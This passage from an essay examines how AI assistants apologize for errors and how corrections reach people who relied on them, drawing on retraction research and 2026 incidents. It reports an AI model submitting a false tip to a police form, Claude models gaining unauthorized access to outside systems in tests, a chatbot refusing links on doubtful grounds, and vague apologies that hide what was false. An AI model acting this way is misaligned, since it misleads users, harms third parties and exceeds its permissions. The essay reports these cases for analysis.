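Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can't really apologize because they lack the beliefs, intentions and moral standing that an apology requires. They use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology, which begins with acknowledging the facts and accepting responsibility, and later includes a commitment to reform, sincere intentions and appropriate emotions such as guilt. Whether a chatbot could ever have such feelings is a hard question, but acknowledging the facts helps the user either way, because it tells them what was false.

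Chatbots often leave that statement out. Magnus and colleagues quote a 2023 reply in which ChatGPT apologized "if my previous response was unclear", which would fit almost any complaint. In another example, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot apologized for the error without being able to identify it, said it understood the frustration and only then asked what the topic had been.

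In their third example, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama model apologized in three replies but made a retraction only in the last. It first refused to provide links and apologized for the inconvenience. When the user asked why, it gave doubtful reasons about copyright and neutrality and repeated the apology. After another objection, it apologized again and said that it should not have made those claims.

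The apologies that Ashktorab and colleagues wrote for the invented paper have the same gap, since even the longer versions never said plainly that the paper didn't exist. Alice already knew this because she had looked for it, but a colleague she had forwarded the reference to would not learn it from the apology.

An apology can still add something useful to a retraction. Suppose the assistant explicitly retracts the certificate diagnosis and then adds, "I'm sorry, because you based your recommendation on my answer." The assistant has accepted the blame, so the engineer needn't wonder whether they described the problem badly. The apology also shows the engineer which part of the report to remove.

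"I'm sorry for any confusion about the certificate" neither admits an error nor identifies the false claim. It suggests that the engineer misunderstood a correct answer, as a newspaper does when it labels the correction of a factual error a "clarification". A simple check is to delete the apology and see whether the remaining text identifies the false claim. If it doesn't, the assistant has apologized without retracting anything.

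## How can a correction reach people who have already used the error?

A retraction helps only the people who see it, and many who relied on the false claim never do. Scientists go on citing retracted papers for years, mostly without mentioning the retraction. An AI assistant can usually tell only the person it is talking to, so everyone else has to hear about the correction from that person or from the company that runs the assistant. The evidence from publishing is about human readers and writers, but a few tests have examined whether AI models repeat retracted research. Two incidents from 2026 also show what AI companies did about errors that had already reached people.

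### Citations after a retraction

*Countering False Beliefs*, a review by Chan, Jones and Albarracín, includes several counts of how often papers were cited after journals retracted them. An early study found that researchers had cited more than 200 retracted articles 2,034 times after their retraction, usually without mentioning the retraction. One paper, about a protein supposedly secreted by abdominal fat, was cited 776 times after its retraction, about three times as often as before. Another, on omega-3 supplements for lung disease, was cited 52 times after its retraction, and only two of those citations mentioned the retraction.

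Those figures stop at 2015. In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider published a much broader count, covering biomedical papers up to 2020. Of 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

Not all of the other 94.6% are failures of communication. Some authors had probably finished their papers before the notice appeared, and others cite a paper in passing without relying on its result. But citations don't include people who used a finding without writing about it, such as a doctor who changed a prescription.

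The number of papers that need such warnings is growing quickly. The Retraction Watch database grew from more than 37,000 retractions in December 2022 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2022) to more than 58,000 by April 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025). Reference-management software uses the database to alert researchers who have saved a retracted paper, even if they had no reason to check it. Many publishers also put a CrossMark button on their articles to show whether the version is current, but it helps only readers who think to click it.

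Neither tool changes what people have already published. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that reported large benefits for students. Other writers had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it, and their articles still contain the claim.

Corrections in the news can also miss the people who saw the error. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 presidential election and reported in 2018 that people who read fake news almost never saw a fact-check of it. An outlet that corrects its own story should reach more of that story's readers, since some of them come back, but how many more is unclear. Chan and colleagues note that very little is known about how often the public hears about scientific retractions.

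People who have used a claim may also be the hardest to persuade. Chan and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Tobias Greitemeyer in which participants read about a finding and then learned that the journal had retracted the study. They still believed the finding more than a control group did, apparently because they had thought of their own explanations for it. The engineer who has written two paragraphs on why certificates expire unnoticed has also come up with explanations for the claim.

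### Assistants that repeat retracted research

AI assistants can also spread retracted findings. According to the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three, so at least two answers referred to a retracted paper without warning. The team noted that the model may not have recognized that the papers were retracted, so its cautions may have had another cause.

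A larger test gave a worse result. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had the smaller GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

Both tests used models from 2024, so their results may not apply to today's assistants, which can search the web. Searching helps if the assistant opens the publisher's page, which carries the notice, rather than an unmarked copy on another site. A safer method is to look up every paper in a database of retractions before relying on it. This works only when the assistant knows which paper a claim came from, but a model that answers from its training may reproduce a finding with no trace of its source.

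Invented references are even harder to correct, because no journal can retract a paper that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading, which suggests but doesn't prove that the tools caused it. If an AI assistant supplied such a reference, the assistant may be the only one that ever retracts it.

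### From the chat to the company's records

If the assistant explicitly retracts the certificate diagnosis, the retraction reaches the engineer and, less reliably, affects the model's later replies, but the original answer remains unmarked earlier in the conversation. The company could fix this by having its software label the original message whenever the assistant retracts a claim, as journals link a notice to a paper. Exported copies would need to carry the label too.

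Some assistants also keep a saved memory, a set of notes that the software copies from one conversation into later ones. If the notes include "User's server failed because of an expired certificate", the assistant may start from that premise in a new chat that doesn't contain the retraction. To prevent this, the assistant needs permission to edit its notes and has to check them whenever it retracts something. Correcting the note is probably better than deleting it, since Pakhomov and colleagues' agents did better with a truthful note than with a cleaned history, at least while the error was still in place. A note such as "The outage came from a failed disk. An earlier diagnosis of an expired certificate was wrong" would also help if the engineer later pasted in the old report.

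If the assistant has access to the report, it can find the sentences that depend on the certificate and propose replacements. Otherwise, it has to ask the engineer about them. The engineer may have paraphrased the diagnosis, so a search for the word "certificate" could miss a line about "lapsed credentials".

Once the engineer has sent the report to someone, the correction has to travel by relay, which is unreliable. Suppose the manager forwarded the report to the purchasing department, which forwarded it to a supplier, and each person passes on a correction 80% of the time. The manager then hears about it with a probability of 80%, the purchasing department with 64% and the supplier with 51%. If the engineer instead writes to all three at once, each has an 80% chance. The assistant can help by asking who has the report and by drafting a message that makes sense to someone who never saw the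 chat:

"The incident report I sent on Tuesday wrongly blames an expired certificate for the outage. A failed disk caused it, so please disregard the recommendation to automate certificate renewal."

If another AI agent has acted on the error, sending it a correction may not be enough. Suppose the company uses an agent to read incident reports overnight and order whatever they recommend, and by morning it has bought renewal software. Correcting the report doesn't cancel the order. The agent would have to receive the correction, identify the order that depended on the report, and have the authority to cancel it. Software can send the correction as an alert, much as it does for retracted papers. But the agent can identify the order only if it recorded the reason for it at the time, for instance by storing the report's identifier with the order. Otherwise, a person has to work out which purchases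 came from the false diagnosis.

### A sign error and a false tip

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts describing an internal AI model's reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

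OpenAI announced the withdrawals in the public repository that held the manuscripts. It put a notice explaining the gap on each withdrawn paper and revised 14 other manuscripts. The revisions ranged from repairing proofs to fixing one outdated citation. In total, OpenAI changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) almost at once. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

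The other case began on July 18, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model had no information about the case, but it filled in the form with the words "I may have information regarding this case", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

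Anthropic discovered on September 28 that its AI model had submitted a false tip, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Police learned of it on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), or October 8, according to Landymore. They then found the tip in the site's records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

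| | OpenAI's manuscripts | Claude's false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Error goes out | October 6 | July 18 |
| Company finds it | By October 7 | September 28 |
| Company tells those affected | October 7, through public notices | October 7, by contacting the police |
| Company tells the public | October 7 | October 9 |
| Time until those affected could know | Less than a day | 81 days |

Of the 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better procedures for writing to the police could have shortened the delay by at most nine days, so most of it came from the failure to detect the error. The false tip was much harder to find than the error in the proof. Anyone who reads a published proof can check its signs, but a false tip sits in a private database and looks much like any other tip.

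OpenAI couldn't know everyone who had downloaded the manuscripts, so it relied on readers to return to the repository. It could trace the error to its own dependent papers, but not to a mathematician's private notes. Anthropic knew who had received the false tip and told them directly, which let the police check whether anyone had acted on it. When a mistake has one known recipient, telling the recipient directly is more useful than any public notice.

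Anthropic's public account was less specific than OpenAI's. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a category of cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, but does not name the organizations involved. Anthropic said it withheld the names to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems and because they had asked not to be named. It notified each government agency concerned, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had minimal impact. Giving recipients a detailed private notice and the public a vaguer one is reasonable when publicity could harm the recipients. It would have been a poor choice for the mathematics, because the people at risk were unknown readers who needed the details.

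In neither case did the model retract anything itself. The companies did it, and neither error was an answer to a customer's question.

### Do companies tell past users?

Suppose the company behind the engineer's assistant discovers that a bug made it misread one type of log for a week and blame certificates for disk failures. Fixing the bug protects future users, but the engineer, whose conversation ended days ago, will learn of the error only if the company discloses it.

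Companies do publish notices about similar faults. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes one in which Anthropic said it had fixed a bug that reduced the quality of some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5, 2025. Users could recheck their work from those eleven days, but they couldn't tell from the notice which answers were bad. No major AI company seems to have an established practice of telling individual users that a particular past answer was wrong.

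European data-protection law comes closest to requiring that corrections reach people who have already used an error, but it covers only information about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under these rules. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. In 2025 it complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children.

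Correcting the data would stop future falsehoods but leave earlier readers misinformed. Article 19 of the regulation requires an organization that corrects personal data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It is far from clear whether this covers everyone who has received a chatbot's false answer, and the exception could easily apply so often that the rule has little effect. Because the article covers only personal data, it would not apply to the certificate diagnosis unless the assistant had blamed a named employee for failing to renew the certificate.

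The practical difficulty is finding the people to notify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the work involved. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

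So a company can search its records on a very large scale, but these were its own tests and internal records, and internet access leaves recognizable traces. A false diagnosis is harder to find because it looks just like a true one, since certificates do expire. Suppose 2,000 of 10 million conversations contain the log error, and an automatic search flags 95% of them along with 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,900 conversations with the error and about 100,000 without it, so fewer than 2% of the notices would be justified. A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise the share to about 64%, but more than a third of the notices would still give people a reason to doubt an answer the bug had not affected.

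Unjustified notices can cause warning fatigue, in which people stop reading notices because most don't concern them. More seriously, they can make someone abandon a correct answer, as a sycophantic concession does. Where it can, a company should therefore search conversations for the conditions that caused the error. If the bug affected only one log format, the software can select the conversations that included that format, which is far more precise than judging whether each diagnosis sounds wrong.

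Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. To notify people, a company has to keep their conversations and search them, and some users choose settings or services to prevent that. An email about a wrong answer on HIV medication could also reveal the question to anyone who shares the inbox. A company should accept that it can't notify users who have deleted their conversations, because secretly keeping copies would be worse than leaving some errors uncorrected.

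Companies may also fear that frequent notices will damage their reputation or invite lawsuits. Evidence from science offers some reassurance about reputation. Chan and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which a retraction generally reduced citations of the authors' earlier papers, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. Customers may be less forgiving than other scientists, and the finding has no bearing on the risk of lawsuits.

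These objections apply to notifying everyone about every error, but much less to labeling the old answer in the user's chat history. Software can add the label automatically, without an email that somebody else might read. The label would reach only people who go back to the conversation, though many will do that when they reuse the answer. For an error that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong drug dose, the company could also message the user, asking them to log in and check an answer from a certain date, without naming the subject. The engineer's case probably wouldn't justify such a message unless the second disk was about to fail.
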